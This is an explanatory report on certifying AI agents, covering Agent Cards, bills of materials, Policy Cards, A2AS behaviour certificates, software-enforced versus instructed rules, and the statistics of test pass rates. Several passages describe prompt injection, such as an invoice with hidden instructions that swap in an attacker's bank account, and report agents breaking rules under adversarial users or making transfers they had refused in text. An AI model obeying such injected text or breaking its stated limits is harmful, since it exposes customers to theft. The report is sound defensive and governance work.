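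The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different companies exchange tasks. Six of the 30 agents in the index support it, all of them business platforms. An agent's operator describes it to other agents by publishing an Agent Card, a file with the agent's name, description, provider, version and address. The card, which the provider can sign, also lists the agent's skills, the input and output formats it supports, and how callers must authenticate themselves.

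This is enough for another agent to find and call the service. But the standard fields don't cover the underlying model, spending limits, human approvals or test results. The provider also chooses the version number, so it can rewrite the system instructions without changing the card. The card is therefore a poor substitute for a certificate, though it is a good place to link to one.

### Bills of materials

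A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP. Wang and colleagues reproduce a CycloneDX file for deepface, a face-recognition project. The file begins with the format version, the time of creation and the tool that made it. One component entry records the package `facenet-pytorch`, version 2.5.3, with its author, licence and a standard package identifier.

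The most useful fields for a certificate are those that identify an exact version. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency with partners abroad, adds component hashes and the author's signature to the US government's 2021 list. It also includes the name and version of the tool that produced the SBOM.

Both formats can now describe AI models. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added separate profiles for AI and for datasets. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI profile records a model's origin, architecture, training and risks. Its requirements reflect SPDX's roots in software licensing. Under the rules on SPDX's *AI* page, every AI package must have a licence entry, while the field list in nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* marks autonomy and the safety-risk assessment as optional.

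CycloneDX includes a model card in the entry for a model. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model, listing its task, architecture, datasets and the earlier model it descends from. According to the documentation of SBoM, a programming library for these files, no other type of component may have a model card. The format can therefore describe the model inside the bill-paying agent in detail, but the entry for the agent as a whole can't include a model card.

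The G7 guidance comes closer to describing a deployment. Its seven groups of fields cover the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The system fields include the intended application and the flow of data to outside services and other agents. The working group considered a field for autonomy and left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements. The guidance also has no field for human approvals. A deployer can use an AI bill of materials for M and much of D, but will have to write H and most of A itself.

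### How accurate the inventories are

The accuracy of an SBOM depends heavily on the tool and the project. Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 public C/C++, Java and Python projects in October 2024, then repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools. In the first test, average agreement between two tools about a project's packages was between 7.8% and 12.8%, depending on the language, and it was no better in the second. On average, the package list from a tool's newer version matched the list from its older version by only about 50%.

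Wang and colleagues compared tools against a reference list of packages for 100 Python projects. The best tool, gh-sbom, found 58.5% of the packages but produced valid files for only 36 projects. The next best, cdxgen, found 43%.

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for cdxgen. The team tested three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, and cdxgen found at least 98.7% of the packages in each language. Syft found 44% of the JavaScript packages and all of the Rust ones, and Trivy found 33% and 84%. The test was easier in one respect, because every project had a lockfile, which pins each package to an exact version. When the team removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty inventories, which a careless reader could take to mean that the program has no outside components.

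Most of the disagreements in this second study were systematic. The tools make different assumptions about which packages to count and how to name them, so a low score need not mean that a tool is broken. Some omissions may be sensible, since packages used only during development don't run in the finished agent. But a relying party can't tell these from missed components unless the SBOM explains its scope. Attackers could also alter an SBOM's contents by confusing the tool that reads the project's files, according to work cited in the literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025).

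A deployer should generate the SBOM from a lockfile and record the tool and its version. It should bind the certificate to the code and the lockfile rather than to a hash of the SBOM, because an update to that tool could change the hash and void the certificate of an agent that hasn't changed.

Inventories of models could be more reliable if developers wrote them while building the models. AIBoMGen, one of the tools that Erfan and colleagues describe, creates a signed inventory during training that records hashes and details of the datasets and environment. A deployer can't reconstruct most of this information after training.

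### Grading changes

Once the certificate identifies the parts, the issuer can decide in advance what a change to each one requires. The grades below are a judgement about risk and not taken from a standard:

| Change | Response | What the deployer or issuer does |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit or removed tool | Note it | Record the date and the new setting |
| New prompt wording | Retest part | Rerun the tests of the agent's behaviour that the wording could affect |
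| New tool that only reads | Retest part | Test the tool, and whether malicious text that it returns affects other actions |
| New tool that can pay, send or delete | Retest all | Test it alone and in combination with the existing tools |
| Model upgrade | Retest all | Rerun every test in which the model takes part |
| Wider permission, such as transfers up to $5,000 | Withdraw | Issue a new certificate after tests at the higher limit |
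| New country | Retest all | Keep the old certificate for the old country and issue a separate one |
| Serious incident or false evidence | Withdraw | Investigate before issuing another |

Checking that a new tool works is not enough, because Yu and colleagues found that models with a transfer tool made transfers that they had refused in text. Widening an agent's permissions ends the certificate at once because the limit stated in the certificate is no longer true. Saparning would also suspend or revoke a certificate after a material incident, when evidence proves wrong or incomplete, or when a regulator changes its thresholds. The issuer then has to publish the withdrawal somewhere that relying parties will check.

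The row on new countries is open to dispute. Saparning expects the same tests and evidence to serve in every jurisdiction, with only the thresholds changing, which would save a company operating in 20 countries a great deal of work. The Vietnamese screening agent is a good reason to doubt this, because tests that contained only English names would never have exposed the missing accents. Evidence about blocking large transfers may carry over, but tests involving language, local customs or local law probably won't.

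The amount of retesting also depends on what each claim relies on. In the fictional certificate, claim C1 is that the payment system blocks every transfer above $1,000. C1 relies on the payment system and on the agent having no other way to send money. A new model affects neither, so C1 can remain valid. A claim that the agent never splits a large payment would rely on the model, the instructions, the tools and the code, and it would lapse if any of them changed.

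If every claim lists the parts it depends on, software can work out which claims a change affects. The deployer can then update one part without losing the whole certificate. But if the issuer overlooks a dependency, an outdated claim will still look valid.

### Strict binding, loose binding and expiry

Under Tuan and Sanyal's rule, any change to the code, model or rule set voids the whole certificate. This is easy to check and leaves nothing to dispute, but it is better suited to agents that seldom change. If an agent changes every week, retesting takes three days, and the deployer releases each change before testing it, the agent has a valid certificate for only four days out of seven.

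The deployer can avoid these gaps by keeping the tested version running until the new one passes. This delays every improvement, including security fixes, and a company that would lose its certificate by closing a security hole immediately has a reason to postpone the fix. An exception for urgent fixes seems sensible, provided that the fix only removes access or closes a known hole. The certificate could be marked provisional until the deployer completes the tests, with a deadline of a few days.

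Loose binding avoids most interruptions. A certificate might cover every minor release of a model, or lapse only when the system moves beyond its approved scope, which is one of Saparning's grounds for revocation. But somebody has to decide when that has happened, and the deployer, who usually knows first, has the most to lose by reporting it. Ten edits to the instructions may also each look trivial, yet together they can produce an agent that behaves quite differently from the one the issuer tested. The deployer should therefore compare each new version with the last one tested, not just with the previous version.

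An expiry date limits the damage from changes that nobody notices or reports. Both proposals include one, but neither recommends a length. If a single unnoticed change is equally likely on any day of a 90-day certificate, the certificate will be out of date for 45 days on average. Cutting the period to 30 days reduces this to 15 but triples the number of renewals. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires retests every quarter.

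A certificate's validity period should depend on how much can change unnoticed. A deployer that runs its own model, with fixed tools and a hash for every file, can justify a longer period than one whose provider may alter the model without notice. Even if the agent never changes, its certificate needs an expiry date, because attackers find new methods and laws change. The period should start on the date of the tests, not the date of the signature, or an issuer could renew a certificate indefinitely by re-signing an old test report.

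## Writing down what the agent may do

Once the issuer has fixed the version, the certificate has to set out what the agent may do. The rules should be precise enough for a program to read the agent's log and pick out every action that broke one. "No transfer above $1,000" is precise enough, whereas two people applying "No unusual payments" to the same log could disagree about which payments broke the rule.

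In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of agents. Only seven contained rules that anyone could verify. Forty-nine gave the agent no rules, 19 gave only goals, such as refusing "unsafe" requests without defining "unsafe", and the remaining five were unclear. Verifiable rules that applied across tasks appeared only in benchmarks for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings, where the designers could list the possible actions in advance.

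### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal use the term operational envelope for the space within which an agent is certified to work. They define it as five parts, E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩. Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering at a US financial company:

| Part | Meaning | Entry for the compliance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π | Permitted actions | Flag a transaction, file either of two reports to the government, escalate to a person |
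| Σ | Subject areas | Money-laundering law, customer identity checks, sanctions |
| Φ | Invariants, which must hold at all times | Never tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report; always verify identity before giving access to an account |
| Γ | Governing regulations | Federal reporting rules and regulators' guidance |
| Λ | Autonomy level | L2, which means acting alone within the limits and escalating when unsure |

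The agent may not approve loans or execute trades, because both are outside Π. The autonomy scale runs from L0, where a person approves every action, to L3, where the agent works alone and reports afterwards. A certificate should name the scale it uses, because the same level can mean different things on different scales. On Feng and colleagues' scale, for example, L2 means that the user and the agent share the work.

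Tuan and Sanyal derive the envelope automatically from a formal description of the company's roles and rules. For example, the permitted actions come from the approval authority of the matching job. This saves work, but a company that lets an employee approve payments of $1,000 expects a few dozen payments a day, and an agent could make thousands.

A record of the agent's behaviour is a sequence of states and actions. It stays inside the envelope if and only if, at every step *i*, the action aᵢ is in Π, the subject matter of the state sᵢ lies within Σ, sᵢ satisfies every invariant in Φ, and sᵢ and aᵢ together satisfy every regulation in Γ.

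Checking each step catches a violation only if the record contains enough information. Suppose a bill-paying agent settles a $2,000 bill with two transfers of $1,000. The action and the amount are permitted each time, so both transfers pass unless the record includes the earlier one. The record therefore needs a running total for each payee.

Some duties also take time to fulfil. Tuan and Sanyal write one in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time: □(amount > 10000 ⇒ ◇ file_ctr). This means that whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent must eventually file a currency transaction report. Their proposed monitor can return a pass, a violation or "inconclusive". Without a deadline, it would return "inconclusive" forever for an agent that never files. A deadline of, say, 15 days would let the monitor reach a verdict.

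The definition also omits the autonomy level, testing only the first four parts of the envelope. An agent certified at L0, which may only make suggestions, could file a report without approval and still count as compliant, because filing is in Π. A deployer that uses this definition should add a fifth test to check that the log contains an approval for every action that needed one.

### The ten sections of a Policy Card

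The envelope defines what to write down but not how to lay it out in a file. Mavračić's Policy Cards provide a layout with ten sections. The example below is a card for an agent that makes payments for a British bank's customers.

| Section | Contents | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, owner, version, dates | Applies to every card |
| `scope` | Application, people involved, jurisdiction | Payments requested by chat or by software over the UK's Faster Payments system |
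| `applicable_policies` | Laws and internal policies | Payment, money-laundering and identity-check rules |
| `controls` | Rules for each action, and exceptions | Three rules, given below |
| `obligations` | Things the agent must do | Give notice of fees and limits, record consent, follow the escalation procedure, keep an audit trail |
| `monitoring` | Logs, detectors, reviews | Logs kept for 90 days, review every 14 days |
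| `kpis_thresholds` | Numerical targets and critical failures | At most 1% violations; 95% of escalations handled on time |
| `change_management` | Approvals, and a plan for backing out a change | Review after a critical failure |
| `assurance_mapping` | Codes for clauses in laws and standards | US, EU and international frameworks |
| `references` | Related documents | Model cards, risk assessments |

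Each rule under `controls` has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. For example, a rule can allow (effect) the agent (subject) to initiate (action) a payment (resource) if the amount is at most 2,000 (condition). Ordinary access-control software has long used this pattern, so a bank may already own a system that can apply such rules.

An exception overrides a rule for a limited time and must have a named approver and a justification. Mavračić's card for a medical triage assistant includes one for remote clinics, which lasts 12 hours and requires the approval of two people. The schema accepts any period written as a number followed by m, h, d or y, even "99y", so an issuer should set a maximum. The letter m is also ambiguous, because it could mean minutes or months.

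The log settings also need thought. If an auditor arrives after the payments agent has run for four months, the bank may already have deleted the first month's records. The triage card requires a full year of logs.

Critical failures are events so serious that a single one triggers an immediate review. For the payments agent, Mavračić lists a transfer without an identity check, a transfer to a party under sanctions, and an override without approval from two people.

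### What the validator checks

A program called a validator checks each card before deployment. It checks that each rule has one of the three permitted effects, and it rejects a card that lacks a required section or contains an unknown field. It also checks that the card's end date is no earlier than its start date, that the bank keeps logs at least as long as the interval between reviews, and that the evidence named in different sections matches. Every card must list at least one critical failure.

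These checks prevent inconsistencies in dates and cross-references but not in the rules themselves, although Mavračić writes that they prevent logically inconsistent policies. In the printed schema a condition is plain text, so the validator would accept `amount <= 20000` from an author who meant 2,000, or the misspelled `amuont <= 2000`. None of the listed checks compares one rule's condition with another's, so a card can pass with rules that conflict or leave cases out. The validator also cannot check whether the bank has connected the card to the agent.

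### A payments agent with three rules

The payments example shows how easily this can happen. Mavračić prints three rules for `initiate_payment`:

| Effect | Condition |
|---|---|
| Allow | Identity check passed, **and** risk score below 0.70, **and** device trust at least 0.5, **and** no sanctions hit, **and** amount at most 2,000, **and** the customer has paid this payee before |
| Require escalation | Risk score at least 0.70, **or** first payment to this payee and amount at least 1,000, **or** device trust below 0.5, **or** location mismatch, **or** screening score from 0.6 up to but not including 0.8 |
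| Deny | Identity check not passed, **or** sanctions hit, **or** suspected mule account, **or** failed tamper check |

A mule account is one that criminals use to move stolen money. The screening score measures how closely the recipient's name matches one on a sanctions list. The rules don't specify a currency, but Faster Payments are in pounds.

Take a customer who has passed the identity check, with a risk score of 0.2, device trust of 0.9, a screening score of 0.1 and no warnings. The table applies the rules to seven payments by this customer, with any differences noted:

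| Payment | Matching rules |
|---|---|
| £500 to a known payee | Allow |
| £500 to a first-time payee | None |
| £1,500 to a first-time payee | Escalate |
| £5,000 to a known payee | None |
| £500 to a known payee, with a sanctions hit and a risk score of 0.85 | Escalate and deny |
| £500 to a known payee with a suspected mule account | Allow and deny |
| £500 to a known payee, with a location mismatch | Allow and escalate |

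The £500 payment to a first-time payee fails the allow rule because the payee is new, but it is too small for escalation, which starts at £1,000 for new payees. The £5,000 payment exceeds the allow rule's £2,000 limit, and no other rule covers large payments to known payees. Neither payment meets a condition for denial.

The payment to the suspected mule account is more worrying. The allow rule doesn't mention mule accounts, so the payment satisfies both the allow rule and the deny rule. Another oddity is that a recipient with a screening score of 0.7 triggers escalation, but one with a score of 0.9, a closer match, does not. The bank presumably records a sanctions hit at 0.8 and above, but the three rules don't require it to.

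Mavračić presents these three rules as a selection, and the full card in the project's public repository may contain others that cover the gaps. A bank that copied only the printed rules would have to cover those gaps itself.

### Finding gaps and choosing a default

Software can find every such gap because there are few combinations of conditions to test. The risk score and device trust each have two ranges that matter, the screening score and the amount each have three, and the other six conditions are either true or false. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2⁶ = 2,304 combinations, which a computer can test in well under a second.

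Four combinations match no rule. They are the two gaps already described, each with a screening score either below 0.6 or at least 0.8. Another 2,060 match more than one rule. Most of these match only the escalate and deny rules, where the worst outcome is that a person reviews a payment the bank should have refused. But 44 match the allow rule and at least one other.

These are counts of combinations, not payments. The four unmatched combinations include some of a bank's most ordinary payments, such as £60 to a new window cleaner. A lawyer might notice these cases in a policy written in prose, but a program could not check all of them.

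A card therefore needs a default for payments that match no rule. If the default is to allow, the £5,000 payment goes through even though the allow rule stops at £2,000. If the default is to deny, the customer can't pay the window cleaner. Escalation is the best default here, if the bank holds the payment until a reviewer answers. The bank should write explicit rules for the common cases and leave the default for the rest, so that reviewers don't start approving payments by reflex.

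The card should also specify what happens when a value is missing. Suppose the service that calculates risk scores fails and returns an empty value (`null`). JavaScript treats `null` as zero in a comparison, so the payment would count as low-risk.

When several rules match, the outcome depends on which takes precedence, and existing payment software uses opposite orders. In Radar, Stripe's fraud-screening service, a payment that matches an allow rule skips the block and review rules. The code of *adk-payments 0.8.2*, a library on docs.rs for agents that make payments, puts deny first, then escalate, then allow. The suspected mule account would receive its £500 under Stripe's order but not under the library's. A merchant may prefer Stripe's order because it protects trusted customers from false alarms, but a bank's agent should put deny first.

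The library also allows a payment unless a check blocks it, even when nobody has set up any checks. That default would be dangerous with Mavračić's three rules, because it would allow the £5,000 payment.

The printed schema has no field for a default or for the order of rules. A bank could add two lines like these:

```json
"default_effect": "require_escalation",
"precedence": ["deny", "require_escalation", "allow"]
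```

It would have to extend the schema first, since the validator rejects unknown fields.

### How many violations the target tolerates

The payments card sets a target violation rate of 0.01 over 30 days, where a violation is a payment attempt whose outcome breaks the policy. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts in that time can break the policy 100 times and still meet the target. If each violation is an unapproved payment of £5,000, those 100 payments total £500,000.

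Some of these count as critical failures, so one transfer to a party under sanctions triggers a review whatever the rate. But the three critical failures that Mavračić lists don't include payments to suspected mule accounts or payments after a failed tamper check, both of which the deny rule forbids. The agent could make 100 payments to suspected mule accounts in a month without missing its target or triggering a review.

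It makes more sense for a bank to set separate targets for different rules than to treat a single target as an alarm level and still investigate each violation. If the payment system is meant to block every transfer over a limit, even one that gets through means the block is broken, so the target should be zero. A target of 1% suits a rule that depends on the model's behaviour, such as explaining fees clearly.

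### Behaviour certificates in A2AS

A2AS, a security framework for agents (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), also uses signed permission files, called behaviour certificates. Each certificate declares which tools, files and other resources an agent may use, and software loads it alongside the agent to enforce those permissions while the agent runs. A company might let an agent read certain files but not write any, or run only approved commands. The developer can issue the certificate, or the company that uses the agent can inspect it and sign its own.

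Behaviour certificates deal mainly with access to resources, while a Policy Card can set rules based on details of a single request, such as its amount or risk score. A deployer could use both, though a certificate alone may be enough for a simple agent. The certificate for one such agent, which answers questions about the weather, lists one model (gemini-2.5-flash) and two tools, `get_weather` and `get_current_time`, according to its developer's description on DEV Community.

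An agent can have a certificate that nothing enforces. In January 2026, the project behind the A2AS framework proposed adding a certificate to DiffGraph-CLI, a program that uses a language model to analyse code changes (A2AS, 2026). The 273-line file declares the program's functions, the files it reads and the exact commands it may run. But the proposal doesn't change the program's code, so the certificate alone can't stop the program from running other commands.

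A2AS certified the project and listed it in a public registry before making the proposal. An automated reviewer then flagged four incorrect module paths and a setting written as "False" where the format's own example has "false". An enforcement program that compares text exactly would treat the two as different. The errors look minor, but somebody should have checked the file against the code before certifying it.

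Enforcement can also come too late. Wallarm's *Behavior Cert* describes a commercial product that compares an agent's behaviour with its signed A2AS certificate and reports departures within seconds. It can also turn a departure into a proposed rule for blocking similar actions in future. Two of the A2AS authors are affiliated with Wallarm, a security company. A report within seconds is useful when an agent reads too many files, but it may come too late to recover money that an agent has sent.

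Wallarm can draft a certificate automatically from an agent's recent behaviour, for a person to review and sign. This is quick, but the draft describes what the agent has been doing, which may not be what it should be doing. If an agent has been reading salary records it doesn't need, the signed certificate will permit that unless the reviewer notices.

### Enforced and instructed rules

A deployer can enforce a rule with software outside the model that checks each action before it takes effect, or put the rule in the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. The first method is far more reliable, even when the wording of the rule is the same.

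In A2AS, the software that applies behaviour certificates inspects tool calls in the program's code. But two other parts of the framework, its "codified policies" and "in-context defenses", are text that A2AS inserts into the model's prompt. One example policy prohibits an email assistant from modifying or sending emails. Although it is called "codified", this policy works only if the model obeys it. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret such text differently, and that small models may not reason well enough to follow it.

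Either a gateway or the agent itself can check actions against a Policy Card. Mavračić's paper describes gateways that evaluate the card's rules and block actions, while Mavračić's company website describes an agent that checks each intended action itself. If the agent's model does the checking, a malicious instruction that misleads the model can also make the check give the wrong result.

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of enforcing rules in software on three benchmarks, in which agents handle airline bookings, control functions in a car, and manage medical records. The model's instructions contained all the rules in every condition, and in one condition software also enforced the rules that it could. Without enforcement, GPT-5 broke at least one of the enforceable rules in 20% of the airline tasks, 21% of the car tasks and 23% of the ordinary medical tasks. When simulated users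 deliberately tried to make the medical agent break a rule, it did so in 62% of tasks. The older GPT-4o broke the airline rules in 52% of tasks.

With enforcement, the violation rate was zero in every case. The software blocks exactly the violations it counts, so this result was guaranteed and doesn't show that the checks were right. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models probably break instructed rules less often. But a relying party would still have to estimate how often they do, and an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake.

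Enforcement didn't make the agents less useful. GPT-5 completed 72% of the car tasks with enforcement and 59% without it. On the medical tasks, it completed 67% with enforcement and 59% without it. The difference on the airline tasks was negligible. When the software blocked an action, it returned an error message with the reason, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this helped the agent find a permitted way to finish the task.

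Software could enforce 93 of the 126 rules in the study (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple measures, such as checking a request's details before carrying it out. The medical rules were the hardest to enforce. Software could enforce 34 of the 57, and some of those also needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A language model wrote the medical rules for the study, so the proportion that software could enforce may not apply to a real hospital's policy.

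An enforced rule is only as reliable as the facts it uses. In the airline benchmark, one check confirms that the person cancelling a ticket owns it, but the agent supplies that person's ID. If someone tricks the agent into supplying the owner's ID, the check passes. A bank should take the customer's identity from the login session and the risk score from its own fraud system, never from the agent.

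The deployer can also remove the agent's ability to break a rule. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) describes a diagnostic agent at a hospital whose access key lets it read patient records but not change them. An instruction hidden in a record can't make the agent alter a prescription with that key.

Each limit in a certificate should therefore name whatever enforces it. The limits for the bill-paying agent could look like this:

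```json
"limits": [
  {"id": "L1",
   "rule": "Each transfer is at most 1,000 USD",
   "otherwise": "deny",
   "enforced_by": "payment system"},
  {"id": "L2",
   "rule": "Transfers to one payee total at most 1,000 USD in 24 hours",
   "otherwise": "require_escalation",
   "enforced_by": "payment system"},
  {"id": "L3",
   "rule": "Do not pressure customers to approve a payment",
   "enforced_by": "instructions only"}
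]
```

L2 replaces the original ban on splitting payments, because software can't tell whether two transfers are parts of one larger payment but can add them up. The new rule is stricter in that a customer who owes the same builder $700 and $600 on one day will need a person's approval for the second transfer. It is also weaker, because an agent could still split a payment across two days.

### Honesty and good judgement

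Hong and colleagues found four kinds of safety rule that software generally couldn't enforce: rules about tone, making things up, following steps in order, and using common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, so somebody has to decide whether "I missed a day's work because of this delay" counts as asking.

A designer can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that software can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". The tool would then stay blocked for a customer who asks for "a refund for my trouble". To enforce the order of steps, the designer could give each step to a separate agent, but that would mean rebuilding the system.

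Rules about actions also miss harm caused by what the agent says. Mavračić's triage card denies the action `issue_diagnosis` in all circumstances. The agent is still allowed to recommend how urgently a patient needs care, and the rule doesn't stop it from adding "this is probably a heart attack." The patient would then have received a diagnosis even though the agent never took the forbidden action.

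The same problem appears in an example from Neelou and colleagues, in which an attacker hides instructions in an invoice so that an agent replaces the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. A behaviour certificate that limits the agent to reading invoices stops it from scheduling the payment, but not from passing the false number to an employee, who then pays the attacker. To prevent that, the company would have to compare the number with its own records of the supplier.

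Mavračić suggests that a card can also include ethical commitments, such as a fairness threshold. The triage card has a bias detector that triggers at 0.1. But this kind of fairness is a property of many decisions together, so software can't use the threshold to allow or deny a single one. Someone also has to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable.

Honesty is partly enforceable when the facts are in a database. After each transfer, the bank could show the customer a receipt generated by the payment system, with the amount and the recipient, so the customer doesn't have to rely on what the agent says. The agent could still give a false reason for a refused payment or mislead the customer about a fee. The certificate should list honesty in the rest of the conversation as a claim backed by test results, not as a limit, because a limit would suggest that something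 enforces it.

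## Backing the safety claims with evidence

When no software enforces a rule, such as the duty to be honest about fees, a relying party depends on test results. "The agent is honest with customers" is too vague to test. A better claim describes a specific behaviour, the test conditions, and how often the agent failed.

### What a claim needs

A well-formed claim has six parts: the property, the test conditions, the measure, the result with its uncertainty, the tester, and a link to the evidence. Here is the honesty claim for the fictional bill-paying agent, rewritten with all six:

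```json
{
  "id": "C2",
  "property": "States the correct fee when a customer asks about one",
  "conditions": "Simulated chats in English, each opening with a different question sampled from real customers' messages",
  "measure": "Chats in which the stated fee differs from the fee table (lower is better)",
  "result": {"failures": 0, "trials": 300, "upper_bound_95": 0.01},
  "tested_by": "Example Payments Ltd (deployer)",
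  "evidence": {"file": "fee-chats.jsonl", "file_hash": "sha256:77ad...c210"}
}
```

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. For example, it doesn't cover the reasons the agent gives for refusing a payment, so the issuer needs another claim for those. But a bank could rerun this test to check whether the result holds.

A missing detail can change the meaning of a test result. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common JSON schema for AI test results. It gives the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a test of toxic language but poor on a coding test. It also cites two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, of 63.7 and 48.8, from testers who used different software. The schema therefore records the settings as well as the score, and it can link to a second file with every prompt, answer and tool call.

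It also labels each result as first-party if the model's developer ran the test and third-party if an independent body did. These labels don't quite fit a deployment, because a deployer that tests its own agent may be independent of the model's developer but is not independent of the agent. A certificate should name the tester and state its relationship to the deployer.

Relying parties can rarely compare one tester's result with another's. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. And 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

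Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records, which makes sense for a public archive meant to include old results. A certificate schema should instead reject any claim that lacks one of the six parts.

### The Trust Certificate and its verdicts

Someone then has to turn the results into a decision. Tuan and Sanyal propose a Trust Certificate that contains the agent's operational envelope, the test scenarios, the result of each scenario, a verdict, the time and a signature. The verdict depends on the share of scenarios that the agent passes:

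| Pass rate | Verdict | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | Approved | The agent may go live |
| 80% up to 95% | Conditional | An authorised person must review it first |
| Below 80% | Rejected | The platform blocks it |

The platform that hosts the agent would apply the verdict, so that a programmer could not bypass it in the agent's code. The gate is still only a design. Tuan and Sanyal describe the two thresholds as illustrative, since nobody has compared them with incident rates among deployed agents. No agent in their pilot reached 95%.

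### How much a pass rate proves

The pilot used sets of 30 scenarios. An agent that passes 29 of 30 has a pass rate of 96.7%, which is enough for approval. But 30 trials are too few to show that the agent would pass 95% of such scenarios in the long run. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 83% to 99.9%. An agent with a true pass rate at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of passing at least 29 of 30.

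A mediocre agent can win approval by luck. If approval requires passing at least 29 of 30 scenarios, an agent that fails one scenario in ten has an 18% chance of approval. That chance rises to 64% if the deployer can try five times with fresh scenarios and submit the best result, so a certificate should list every attempt. Even a good agent with a true pass rate of 96% has a 34% chance of missing approval.

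*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) recommends adding a third verdict to pass and fail, "inconclusive", for tests with too few trials to decide. If the required pass rate is 95%, 29 passes in 30 trials would be inconclusive. A tester needs 59 passes in 59 trials, or 92 in 93, to be 95% confident that the true pass rate is above 95%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that learns by trial and error, also finds that the required number of trials rises quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one.

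For serious failures, a relying party usually wants a rate far below 5%. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is called the rule of three. Bhardwaj puts the model costs of one complex agent run at $5 to $15. The last column below is based on that range.

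| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | $45–$135 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $150–$450 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,500–$4,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $15,000–$45,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | $150,000–$450,000 |

Simple tasks cost far less to test. Bhardwaj's 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. Bhardwaj also cut the number of trials 78% by stopping each test as soon as the result was clear. Stopping early helps when an agent is plainly better or worse than required, but it can't reduce the number of consecutive trials without a failure needed to establish a very low failure rate.

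The first row applies to the fictional certificate's original claim that the payment system blocks every transfer above $1,000, because only nine of the 600 test requests tested that block. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a claim about rare events needs a count of how often the system was exposed to the danger. Nine attempts are too few to rule out a failure rate above 25%. The company could easily get better evidence by sending thousands of oversized transfers to a test copy of the payment system, without involving the model. These should include amounts just above the limit, such as $1,000.01.

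Some proposals set reliability targets far higher than their tests could demonstrate. Khan and colleagues give the example of a healthcare agent whose safeguards must stop unauthorised access to records within 200 milliseconds, with at least 99.9% reliability. Demonstrating this would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, but they propose only 50 to 100 scenarios.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a fictional safety case with an even stricter target. Its main claim is that a coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm in three months. Nobody can establish this claim by counting clean runs, because each trial lasts three months and 30,000 clean trials would take 7,500 years of operation.

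### What the scenarios leave out

A high pass rate is not evidence that an agent follows rules the scenarios don't test. Tuan and Sanyal try to prevent such gaps by generating scenarios from a formal rule set for the industry. For each regulation, they generate at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. If the rule has a numerical threshold, they include amounts just above and below it. Other scenarios cover business calculations and attacks.

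In the pilot, the model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote scenarios from four different inputs: the agent's role and industry alone, five user personas combined with six types of scenario, passages retrieved from the rule set, and the structured rule set itself. With each input, it wrote three sets of 30 scenarios for each of five test areas, for a total of 1,800. The areas were financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam.

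Tuan and Sanyal compared the scenarios with 125 requirements from laws and other primary sources, 25 for each area. They also gave agents 25 deliberate faults, such as a wrong threshold, and checked whether the scenarios exposed them.

| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Personas | 33.1% | 53% |
| Retrieved passages | 45% | 57% |
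| Structured rule set | 48.3% | 40% |

The structured rule set covered significantly more requirements than the personas, and the result held when two other models wrote the scenarios. Its lead over the other two methods could have been due to chance. In Vietnamese banking, retrieved passages covered more requirements than the rule set (57% against 49%). The rule set was also no better at detecting faults. An issuer that already has a searchable collection of regulations may gain little by building a formal rule set.

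The framework requires the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, but they covered only 48.3%, or about 12 of the 25 requirements in each area. An agent could have passed all 30 scenarios and received the verdict "approved" while breaking any of the other 13.

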